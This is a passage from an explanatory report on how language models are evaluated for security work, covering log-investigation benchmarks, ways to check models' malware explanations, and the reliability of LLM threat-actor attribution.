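Models do much better when a question tells them where to start. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses for demonstrations. The logs fill 57 database tables, and the test has 589 questions. The researchers linked each security alert to the accounts, files and addresses it mentioned, and a language model used those links to write the questions. Each question gives the details of one alert and asks for something connected to another, so the agent has to query the database to get from the first to the second.

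Microsoft developed the test with university researchers. The company says this method avoids the guessing that multiple choice allows, and that its product teams can use the test to compare models' performance and cost (Microsoft, 2025).

A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn part of a point if it contains something from the path to the solution: 0.4 for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. A model's average reward can therefore be higher than the share of questions it answered correctly. In the latest version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582, about twice GPT-4o's 0.293.

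One of the eight attacks resembles the wholesaler's. In this 80-minute attack, a document with a macro installed a PowerShell backdoor, a hidden way back into the computer. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.754 on the 82 questions about this attack, better than on most of the others.

However, these logs already contained 430 alerts about that attack. To see how much alerts matter, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all the attacks with different parts of the database. It scored 0.260 with the whole database, 0.213 without the alerts and 0.459 with only the alerts. The last score is high partly because the researchers had built the questions from the alerts, which therefore contained the answers. The test without alerts is closer to the work of an analyst hunting for an intruder that no other product has noticed.

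The most recent models appear in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which tested agents in mid-2026 on a public 2017 exercise from Splunk, which makes log-search software. The exercise has 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. For 23 of them, the agent also received the answers to earlier questions, so it usually continued an investigation rather than starting one.

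The second column below gives the share of points each agent earned with access to the logs. For the last column, the researchers gave the model only the question, without the logs or any other tools.

| | With logs and tools | Question only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
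| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Three of the models earned about half of the points without access to any log records. They had probably learned some of the answers in training, because the exercise has been public for nine years and solutions are online. Some questions may also be easy to guess. The scores that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna earned with the logs are better evidence of skill, because both scored poorly without them.

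The same check would be useful for HIDBench, since its logs are public too. Sun and colleagues left the names of the collections out of their prompts and found no sign of memorised answers in the output. This is reassuring, but a model could have memorised that a certain file name belongs to an attack without its output showing where it learned this.

Small differences between the agents' scores mean little. Kassianik and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 models again later in July, after OpenAI verified their account, and all three scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower. They could not determine the cause. More searching also did not guarantee a better score. Claude Fable 5 used its tools 309 times in 93 attempts, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used them 4,450 times and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score only to 73.9%, apparently because extra searches help little once an agent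 has overlooked the important field in the log.

### Why larger models win in some tests

Anand and colleagues concluded that smaller models often do as well as larger ones, but size clearly helped in the Alpine Ski House test. GPT-4.1 scored 0.338, its mini version 0.271 and its nano version 0.136.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. An AuditBench model reads a chunk once and gives its findings, whereas an agent at Alpine Ski House has to work out how the database is organised, write valid queries and use each result to choose the next step. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If an investigation takes ten steps and all must succeed, an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of investigations, and one that manages 90% finishes about 35%. Wu and colleagues found that models whose queries worked more often also tended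 to earn higher rewards (a correlation of 0.86).

False alarms also matter a lot in AuditBench, and their rate depended more on the model's developer than on its size. On OpTC triage, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless chunks, while the larger Gemini model flagged 80% and the smaller one 79%. A larger model may have more knowledge of attacks and still be just as likely to label something suspicious.

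The AuditBench comparison is also somewhat biased towards small models. For each task, AuditBench compared the best of three smaller models with the best of two larger ones, which gave the smaller group an extra chance of a lucky result. Most tasks had five or fewer attack scenarios in each set of recordings, so catching one more could change the ranking. The larger group did better on three of the four tasks when the models were given the original log lines instead of graphs.

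A model's age can matter as much as its size. In the Alpine Ski House test, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, scored 0.368 and beat the older and presumably larger GPT-4o. A company choosing a model to analyze its logs would learn more by testing current models of several sizes on its own harmless activity than by relying on either study's ranking.

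## How can a model's explanation be checked?

The most reliable way to check an explanation is to split it into separate claims and compare each one with a known answer, a line of code, or a log entry. This is slow, so researchers who test models on hundreds of files often use a faster method, such as asking another model to grade the text. The table lists the main checks, roughly from strongest to weakest.

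| Check | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing extracted facts with known answers | The facts are right | Errors in anything without a known answer |
| Tracing each claim to a line of code or log | Evidence for the claim exists | A false conclusion from true details |
| Observing the sample in a sandbox | The behaviour happened in that run | Behaviour the run did not trigger |
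| Removing the blamed code | Detection depended on that code | A wrong account of what the code does |
| Expert rating | A specialist judged the explanation accurate | Errors the specialist did not look up |
| Rating by another model | The text agrees with that model's reading of the evidence | Errors both models make |
| Text similarity | The wording resembles a reference text | False statements in similar words |

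The order is approximate. For example, an expert who traces every claim to the code provides much stronger evidence than one who only reads the explanation.

### True of the malware, or true of the model

An explanation can be right about the malware and still give the wrong reason for the model's verdict. Suppose a model flags the wholesaler's document because of its file name, but its explanation is that the macro starts PowerShell. The macro does start PowerShell, but the model might miss it in a file with a different name. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures, which can disagree.

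In *LADE*, Gwak, Strier and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its reasoning before its verdict, because a model that gives its verdict first may then justify it instead of weighing the evidence.

*MARS* (Choi, 2026) restricts the model to listing claims about a program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. Ordinary software then adds up fixed weights to reach a verdict, so anyone can see exactly which claims produced it. But on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, all six models tested were more accurate when they gave the verdict themselves, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. No expert checked the claims, so they could also be false.

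An analyst with an infected computer mainly needs to know whether the explanation is true of the malware.

### Known answers, lines of code and test runs

The Emotet test checked the models' output against known answers by counting invented domains. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a similar check on prose. Its system finds a function in a compiled program that resembles known malware, and a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, explains the resemblance. For 120 explanations, the researchers searched the program's source code for every algorithm or constant the model had named. Of 527 such references, 11 (2.1%) had no match in the code. Most of the 11 were too specific, such as calling a custom calculation CRC-32, which is a standard one. The search could not show whether the model had described an algorithm's purpose correctly.

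Without source code, the researchers had to trace claims to the program's assembly instructions. They split 500 explanations into 2,148 claims and sorted them into three types:

| Type of claim | Number | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mechanical (such as constants and loops) | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural (such as which system functions the code uses) | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
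| Behavioural (such as the code's role in an attack) | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |

Behavioural claims, such as that the code steals passwords, were about fifteen times as likely to be unsupported as mechanical claims, such as how a loop works. The wholesaler's director would ask about the behavioural claims, and a correct description of a loop gives little reason to trust them.

Claude Opus 4.5 did the tracing with access to the assembly instructions. A reverse engineer with 11 years' experience then checked 200 of the claims and disagreed with the model on 19. Only three of the disagreements were over whether a claim was supported or unsupported, and the other 16 involved the "partly supported" category.

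A model's conclusion can be wrong even if every detail in its explanation is accurate. Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that most of their models shared and checked the models' reasoning against the logs. The task called "clear_logs" existed and ran the file that the models named, but it was harmless, and the models mistook it for an attack.

One way to check an explanation is to trace the connections between events as well as the events themselves. Gwak and colleagues let their system classify a series of commands as an attack only if there is a verifiable link between them, such as one command creating a file that another runs. Two suspicious commands run a minute apart would not meet this requirement without such a link.

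Models also make mistakes when they map real details to ATT&CK techniques. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on Android malware. For the spyware GolfSpy, the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, listed nine techniques that were not in the reference list, including one whose technique number does not exist. In another case, the program had only lightly disguised some text, but the agent reported an encrypted channel.

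The researchers' own system, Malaika, listed three such techniques for GolfSpy. On 20 apps, it averaged 37 techniques outside the reference lists, compared with 110 for Claude Code, but it also found fewer than half as many of the listed ones (75 against 159). The lists describe whole malware families, so some techniques counted as errors may be correct for a particular app.

Malaika has a second agent review the evidence for each finding. Removing this reviewer raised the number of unlisted techniques only from 37 to 40, while replacing the tools that locate relevant code with ordinary file browsing raised it from 37 to 121. Better access to the code therefore seems to have helped much more than the second agent's review. Choi cautions that if the same kind of model reads the same evidence twice, it may repeat the same mistake.

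A sandbox record can confirm some claims that code alone cannot, such as that a program contacted a server and did not just include the functions to do so. A run with no recorded activity proves much less. Choi's test machine, for example, observes each program for 60 seconds, so it would record nothing from malware that waits two minutes before acting. His system also marks failed runs as missing evidence, so that nobody mistakes them for runs in which the program did nothing.

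### Deleting the code that the model blames

In *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*, Wang, Topolovec and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by removing code. They gave five open models 396 PowerShell scripts, 196 malicious and 200 harmless, with the comments removed. Each model judged whether a script was malicious, marked the lines responsible and explained them.

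The researchers then deleted the marked lines from the malicious scripts and submitted the rest to VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 vendors' security products. On average, 40.3% of the products had flagged the original scripts. If the model had marked the right code, fewer should flag the shortened versions.

| | Accuracy | Harmless scripts flagged | Malicious scripts missed | Fall in detections (percentage points) | Lines deleted | Scripts with no detections left |
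|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 26.2 | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 91.2% | 3.0% | 12.4% | 25.0 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 90.2% | 1.5% | 14.3% | 25.8 | 20.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.6% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 27.6 | 29.4% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 28.1% | 2.6% | 23.3 | 15.9% | 15.1% |

The models differ most in their false alarms. Gemma missed the fewest malicious scripts but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones, while Mixtral flagged almost none. Small differences in accuracy are less meaningful because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. For example, Llama's two error rates imply an accuracy of about 93%, which differs from its published accuracy.

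Every model missed the same four malicious scripts. Some collected account details or took screenshots, which administrators' tools also do, and on average only 18.1% of the security products had flagged them. The models also had trouble with long scripts, especially if the malicious part came near the end.

After the deletions, an average of 13% to 17% of the products still flagged the scripts. In a typical case, the number of products flagging a script might fall from 28 to about 10. Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment three times with very similar results, and the falls were statistically significant.

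But the tests compared each script only with its own original, so they do not show that deleting the lines the model chose reduces detections more than deleting other lines would. Deleting other lines could also reduce detections, because a security product may recognise a file by its hash, which changes with any edit, or by a distinctive piece of text that has little to do with the harm. The researchers could have checked this by deleting the same amount of code at random and comparing the results, but they describe no such control.

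In a second version of the test, the models marked only the lines they were highly confident about. This halved the share of lines deleted for Llama, from 14.7% to 7.3%, but detections still fell by 23.5 points, compared with 26.2 in the first version. Llama may have identified the most important lines, or almost any edit might have caused much of the fall. Deleting random lines as a control would help to decide between these explanations.

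The share of lines deleted is also a poor measure of precision. A single line can contain an entire encoded program, so a model that marks one line in a hundred may have marked most of the file.

Deleting lines from a script may break the pattern that detection products search for and leave other harmful code in place. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret a script with no detections left as one in which the model found all the malicious code. A sandbox could provide better evidence by showing whether the specific behaviour that the model described disappears along with the lines.

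Even with a good control, the test would check the model's choice of lines, which is useful to an analyst with a long script, but not its explanation of them. In the paper's example, Llama marked lines that decode a hidden program and run it in memory. It described those steps correctly, but said only that the hidden text "might contain malicious code or data". Deleting the lines would have the same effect on the VirusTotal result even if Llama had confidently called the hidden program ransomware.

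The researchers also added SHAP values from an older detector. These values estimate how much each feature of a file contributed to that detector's verdict. With them, detections fell by less for four of the five models. The researchers suspect a mismatch, because the older detector had learned from Windows events while the language models were reading code.

The deletion test covered only malicious scripts. Gemma's explanations for its false alarms, on about 56 harmless scripts, therefore went unchecked.

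### Experts who rate explanations

Experts can notice errors without an answer key, but they do not always agree. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers rated 420 explanations of possible security flaws in code. One judged 97.6% of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, and the other 99.5%. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the figures were 58% and 66%.

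The reviewers gave the same correctness rating in 83.1% of cases. This sounds high, but they would often agree by chance because both rated most of the explanations correct. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.501, which implies that the reviewers would have agreed on about 66% of the ratings by chance. Even after they reconsidered their disagreements using written guidelines, their agreement was only about halfway between that level and 100%.

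Experts may also respond to style. In *AutoMalDesc* (Apostu, Preda and colleagues, 2026), human judges compared summaries of short scripts from two versions of a model. They preferred the earlier version 54 times and the later one 53 times. These preferences mostly reflected differences in length, detail and structure. The judges also found 27 hallucinations, 13 from one version and 14 from the other. An analyst would learn more from those errors than from the preferences, which would be split about evenly whether the versions were equally good or equally bad.

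When six language models judged the same kind of comparison, three preferred the earlier version and three preferred the later one, so which version looked better could depend on which model was the judge.

### Language models as judges

AuditBench also used a model as a judge. For each attack in its logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the ATT&CK description with the benchmark's own record of the attack into a reference paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how well the paragraph supported each model's explanation, from 1 to 5, deducting points for contradictions and for irrelevant details about harmless activity.

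| Task | Average | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Triage | 3.79 | 4.27 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.36 | 3.34 |
| Exfiltration | 4.23 | 5.00 | 4.52 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Persistence | 4.42 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.12 |
| Lateral movement | 4.64 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.80 |

The Gemini models scored lowest on triage, even though a judge might favour models from its own developer. The judge could also compare each explanation with a factual record, which is a better check than asking whether the explanation sounds right.

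To validate the judge, two of the researchers rated 30 explanations themselves. Their agreement with each other was only 0.409 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.575. The judge came within one point of the consensus in 28 of the 30 cases, but this is easy if most ratings are 4 or 5. Anand and colleagues call the method reasonably reliable. That seems fair for averages, but so few ratings are weak support for trusting the score of any single explanation.

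The main problem is that the judge rated only correct detections. GPT-5's explanations of lateral movement scored a perfect 5.00, but it found only two of the 24 movements when reading the logs as graphs. A model that reports only the obvious cases can score well on its explanations while missing nearly all the others.

The explanations for false alarms were not rated. In the OpTC triage test, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 harmless chunks of logs, and an analyst would have had to read its reasons for each without knowing beforehand which alarms were false. It therefore matters a lot whether the wrong explanations are as persuasive as the right ones, and the scores of 3.79 to 4.64 don't show whether they are.

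A study of a different security task gives some reason for concern. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), four security trainers rated a model's explanations of code scanner warnings, and 90% of their accuracy ratings were good or very good. But the researchers had noticed earlier that the model tended to treat every warning as correct, so its explanations implied a real flaw even when the scanner was wrong.

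### Similar words, different facts

Wang and colleagues also used BERTScore to compare the models' explanations with reference explanations from VirusTotal. BERTScore represents each token as a list of numbers, matches it with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. All five models scored between 82.5% and 84.5%, which the researchers interpret as high agreement.

These percentages are BERTScores, which measure how similar two texts are, not the share of statements that are correct. Even unrelated texts score well above zero. In a test on descriptions of code, *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) reports a median of about 75 for unrelated pairs and 84 for matching ones.

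*BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the method, describes a way to correct for this, using the average score of randomly paired sentences as a baseline:

corrected score = (raw score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

The baseline depends on the language model used to compute the scores. In the example on the software's download page, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the correction turns 0.959 into 0.759, so the baseline for the default English model must be about 0.83. If Wang and colleagues used that model without the correction, applying it would change their scores to between −0.04 and 0.08, where 0 is the average for random pairs. This is only an estimate because they do not name their model. With a lower baseline, their original scores could indicate a much closer match.

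An explanation can closely match the reference and still be false. "The script downloads a file and runs it" and "The script downloads a file and deletes it" differ by one word, but only the first describes how malware reached the bookkeeper's computer. A correct explanation can also score lower because it uses different words or mentions something the reference omits. With its default model, the software cuts off texts longer than 510 tokens, so an error near the end of a long explanation might not affect the score.

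Wang and colleagues concede that BERTScore does not fully capture factual correctness, and they plan to add human expert ratings. Their deletion test is better evidence because it at least depends on the script itself.

### One explanation, claim by claim

Suppose a model reads the wholesaler's macro and writes this explanation: "The macro starts when someone opens the document. It sends an encoded command to PowerShell, which downloads a file from oaktables.example and runs it. The file steals saved passwords. The random variable names show that a professional criminal group wrote the macro."

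| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The macro starts when someone opens the document | Find the procedure that starts automatically in the extracted code | Correct |
| It sends an encoded command to PowerShell | Find PowerShell's command line in the endpoint log | Correct |
| The command downloads a file from oaktables.example | Decode the command with an ordinary decoder and compare the domain | Wrong: the domain is oak-tables.example |
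| PowerShell runs the file | Find the new process and its parent in the process tree | Correct |
| The file steals saved passwords | Run the macro in a sandbox | Unsupported: the server no longer responds, so the file never arrives |
| A professional criminal group wrote the macro | Look for evidence in the code beyond the random names | Unsupported: anyone can use a program that randomises names |

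Three of the six claims are correct, and the wrong domain differs from the real one by a single hyphen. That hyphen would barely change a text-similarity score, and a hurried expert could miss it. Deleting the line that starts PowerShell would probably reduce antivirus detections whether the file steals passwords or encrypts documents, so the drop wouldn't show which of these the file does.

The analyst can correct the domain immediately. Somebody has to examine the copy on the bookkeeper's computer to find out whether the file steals passwords. Until then, the company should not assume that changing its passwords is enough. The claim about a criminal group should stay out of the incident report because nothing in the macro supports it.

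## Can a model say who is behind the malware?

A language model can often name a plausible group, but it is wrong too often for its answer alone to justify accusing that group. In the two main public tests, GPT-4 named the right group for 52% of 50 threat reports in 2024, and GPT-5 did so for 39% of 100 different cases in 2025, or 63% with web search. Some of the correct answers probably came from recalling the published attribution or happening to find it online, because the testers took every case from a report whose author had already named the group.

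### From a file to a sponsor

Attribution involves several claims, and each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

| Level | The claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware family | This file shares its origins with earlier samples | Comparison of the code |
| Tool set | The attacker used these programs together | Files and logs from several stages of the intrusion |
| Activity cluster | The same people probably carried out these intrusions | Overlaps in servers, tools, victims and timing |
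| Named group | The cluster belongs to a group that analysts already track | A documented history, and overlaps that other groups do not share |
| Sponsor | A government or other organisation directed or paid the group | Mostly evidence from outside the computers, such as intercepted messages, informants or payments |

An activity cluster is useful even if nobody can name the people behind it, because defenders can search for its servers and tools. Many groups have labels such as APT41. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time and often work for a government.

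Uncertainty accumulates when each claim in an argument depends on the one before it. An analyst who is 90% sure of each of the five claims, assuming the previous one is true, should be only about 59% sure who the sponsor is (0.9 to the fifth power).

*APT-MMF* (2024), which describes an attribution system, separates reconstructing an attack from naming the attacker. Most rules that experts write by hand help with the reconstruction. According to the paper, different groups reuse the same malware, so malware alone is a weak basis for naming the group behind an attack. At the furniture wholesaler, an analyst who recovers the second file might identify its malware family within minutes and still not know who sent the invoice.

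Language models have little access to evidence about who sponsors malware. Talos, Cisco's threat-research team, points out that organisations with intercepted communications or human informants may be the least willing to publish what they know, because publishing it could expose their methods.

### Techniques that half the groups use

Analysts have long hoped that attackers' habits would identify them better than file hashes and domains, which are easy to change. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) tested this idea with two public databases. ATT&CK described 152 groups, and Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and attackers, had 800.

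Saha and colleagues looked for behaviour that the ATT&CK and Malpedia databases linked to only one group. In ATT&CK, only 34% of groups had a unique technique, while 73% had a unique piece of software. In Malpedia, 24% had unique software. They attribute this mainly to thin coverage of less famous groups, many of which have few published reports. After they combined both databases and added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from the reports, 64% of the groups still had no unique behaviour.

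The attack on the wholesaler's bookkeeper illustrates the problem. It used, or came very close to using, the four techniques that the most groups in ATT&CK share: getting a user to open a malicious file (79 groups), copying further tools to the victim's computer (76), sending a targeted email attachment (72) and using PowerShell (69). Roughly half of the groups have used each one.

A group without a unique technique might still have a distinctive combination of common ones, which this study was not designed to measure. But a technique may look unique only because nobody has reported another group using it. ATT&CK linked 46% of its techniques to no group, although somebody had presumably seen attackers use them.

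### One group with several names

Security companies name groups independently, so a single group can have several names. *CTIConnect* (2025) gives the example of "APT29", "Cozy Bear" and "Nobelium". The companies also see different victims and draw the boundaries of a group differently, so two names may refer to overlapping sets of intrusions rather than exactly the same people.

*Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025) combined the public lists that match one security company's names for threat groups with another's. The paper found that companies introduce temporary names, change their classifications and sometimes disagree about where one group ends. It also found some plain errors, including some caused by a group sharing its name with a tool or an operation. The combined map therefore shows what companies have published, and parts of it may be wrong.

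Names also affect a model's score. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested whether models could extract group names from threat reports. When the scoring software accepted known aliases, one model's precision rose from 0.39 to 0.57, although its answers had not changed. Some reports never used the group's usual name. Five reports on Gamaredon, for example, called the activity "Operation Armageddon".

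### Clues that somebody planted

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The official website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets, and reporters at the opening ceremony lost their Wi-Fi. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, reports that within days researchers had found features they associated with attackers from China, Russia and North Korea.

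Cisco Talos went through the main clues:

| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| It looked for a file with a familiar type of name | Lazarus (North Korea) | The earlier file names were public |
| It erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | A published analysis described the same method |
| It shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3 (China) | That tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
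| It created encryption keys with an unusual function | APT10 (China) | Only APT10 was known to use it, but somebody could have copied it |
| It spread and collected passwords like the NotPetya malware of 2017 | NotPetya's makers | Both used code from Mimikatz and ordinary Windows tools |

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, at first leaned towards Lazarus because the malware's Rich header, a hidden record of the tools used to build a Windows program, matched Lazarus samples. Kaspersky changed its mind after investigators visited an affected site in South Korea and found motives and methods that did not fit Lazarus. They then checked the header by hand and found that it did not match the code in the file. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus sample.

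Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* came out on 14 February 2018, while other analysts were naming suspects. It reported many leads but no conclusive attribution, and suggested that the conflicting similarities might be a deception.

In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to NotPetya had therefore pointed to the eventual suspects, but in 2018 it looked no stronger than the clues that pointed elsewhere. A language model given only the file would have had the same conflicting clues as the analysts, but not the evidence from the site visit.

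### How much one clue is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a group is responsible once an analyst has found a clue. Suppose that, before looking at the tools, the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain group carried out an intrusion. The group uses a particular tool in 80% of its intrusions, and other attackers use it in 30% of theirs. The numbers are invented, but they are easy to follow if the analyst imagines 1,000 similar intrusions:

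| | Tool found | Tool not found | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The group | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other attackers | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The tool appears in 350 intrusions, and the group carried out 80 of them, so the probability is 80/350, or about 23%. The general formula, where G means that the group is responsible and T that the analyst found the tool, is:

P(G | T) = P(T | G) × P(G) ÷ [P(T | G) × P(G) + P(T | not G) × P(not G)]

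The clue more than doubles the probability that the group is responsible, but it is still more than three times as likely that someone else is. An explanation based only on how often the group uses the tool would leave out two of the three numbers needed for the calculation.

A second tool with the same percentages would raise the probability to 44% if attackers choose the two tools independently. If both come in the same free package, finding the second leaves the probability at 23%. This dependence can easily be missed when a model or an analyst lists five similarities that all come from one piece of shared code.

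Planted clues also make attribution less certain, and attackers have the most reason to copy the clues that seem most distinctive. If a function appears in 80% of a group's intrusions and only 0.1% of everyone else's, finding it raises the probability that the group is responsible from 10% to 99%. If a security company then publishes the function and copies begin to appear in 5% of other attackers' intrusions, finding it would raise the probability to only 64%. An analyst who still uses the 0.1% figure would be far too confident.

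Nobody knows these percentages precisely. The gaps that Saha and colleagues found in public databases make it especially hard to estimate how often other attackers use a tool. The starting probability is also a matter of judgement. It should be much lower than 10%, for example, if the victim is a furniture seller and the suspected group spies on foreign ministries.

### Reports with the name removed

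*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the first tests of attribution by language models. The researchers collected 50 reports from well-known security companies and replaced the names of the responsible group and its campaigns with placeholders. Each model then had to name the group. The researchers checked the answers by hand so that aliases would count as correct.

Another category, "plausible", covered reports that did not contain enough detail to identify the group. In one such case, GPT-4 named APT35 when the answer was MuddyWater. Both groups operate from Iran and have similar targets, so GPT-4 probably still had the right country. In a worse error, it named APT29, a Russian group, when the answer was APT41, a Chinese one. Its explanation was that APT29 had been active since 2012 and carried out espionage for a state, a description that would fit many groups.

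The last two columns split the reports into those published before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Correct | Correct or plausible | Correct, before cutoff | Correct, after cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 18 of 31 | 8 of 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 80% | 18 of 31 | 8 of 19 |
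| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 62% | 2 of 4 | 20 of 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 74% | 9 of 26 | 10 of 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 36% | 3 of 12 | 11 of 38 |

Alam and colleagues concluded that memorisation helps to some extent, because most models did better on older reports. The samples are too small to show this convincingly. GPT-3.5 had only four older reports, and Gemini 1.5 did slightly better on newer reports. For GPT-4, the difference between 58% and 42% could easily be due to chance.

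*AthenaBench*, a follow-up by Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), tested models on identifying the attackers in 100 cases. GPT-5 turned each report into a list of facts that referred to the attackers only as "they", and people checked the lists for phrases that gave away the answer. GPT-5 scored 39%, GPT-4o 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31%, and the open models between 15% and 26%. GPT-5 also answered 92% of multiple-choice questions on threat intelligence correctly, so knowing the subject did not make it good at identifying attackers.

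These scores are also imprecise. The testers released half of the cases as a smaller test, and GPT-5 scored 30% on it, which implies about 48% on the other half. A company that compared two models on 50 cases could see a gap that large even if the models were equally good.

*CyLens* (2025) reports that its specialised models were much more accurate than general ones. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.7% on identifying threat actors, compared with 40.3% for GPT-4o. One of its examples raises doubts about what the test measured. The question concerned Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and the expected "threat actor" was Mirai, a family of malware. OpenAI's o1 answered "outside attacker", which the paper treats as a failure. But many unrelated attackers exploited Log4Shell, so the vague answer may have been more sensible unless the question contained other evidence.

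Identifying the attacker is harder still. Chen and colleagues included attribution in their test of a threat-intelligence team's work because an analyst has to combine evidence instead of copying a name from the page. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey that reviews their results, concludes that none of the older models they tested handled complex attribution well enough for analysts.

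### Did the model work it out or remember it?

The published example from AthenaBench names three pieces of malware, including TOUGHPROGRESS, and several web addresses that the attackers used. The correct answer is APT41. A model that has read an article linking TOUGHPROGRESS to APT41 can answer without weighing any of the other evidence. An analyst could legitimately use the same article, but success on such a case is weak evidence of how well the model would do with malware that nobody has written about.

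Web search raised GPT-5's attribution score by 24 percentage points, but its score on identifying attack techniques by only 3.6. Although Alam and colleagues had reworded the reports to make the originals harder to find, the large gain suggests that many of the answers GPT-5 had missed were available in published text. The improvement is encouraging for a company facing a well-documented group, but less relevant to one facing a new group.

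Testing a model on reports published after its training cutoff only partly prevents it from answering from memory, because a new report may describe a group's familiar tools and targets, which the model has already read about. For a stricter test, testers could invent several groups, give the model a profile of each, and ask which of them carried out a new intrusion, with "none of these" as a possible answer. Because the groups are invented, the testers would know the correct answer and the model could not have memorised it.

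The answer keys are also weak because they come from the security companies that wrote the reports. The tests therefore measure agreement with published attributions, some of which are probably wrong. If a company blamed the wrong group, a model that correctly disagrees loses the point.

### When a model is 90% confident

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 attributions that it makes with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence p:

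P(the answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Testers usually group answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error. They find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. Suppose a model makes 60 attributions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It makes another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The first gap is 0.15 and the second is 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

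A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that gets 39% of cases right and always reports 39% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst could not use its confidence to decide which answers to check first.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports averaging about 3,000 words. Earlier studies had reported high precision, but on single sentences or short paragraphs. The models identified the responsible group's name in the full reports with 87–89% precision. This is a reading task, since the report usually contains the name.

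The models did worse when they received a group's name and description and had to supply other facts about it. They gave the correct country for 70% to 78% of groups. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered Mistral's figure from 78% to 64%.

Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration only for GPT-4o, using the token probabilities of its answers. The calibration error was 0.16 for group names in reports, 0.19 for a group's country and 0.45 for its type, such as criminal or state-sponsored. Worked examples raised the country error to 0.38. An automatic system that kept only high-confidence answers would therefore have kept many wrong ones.

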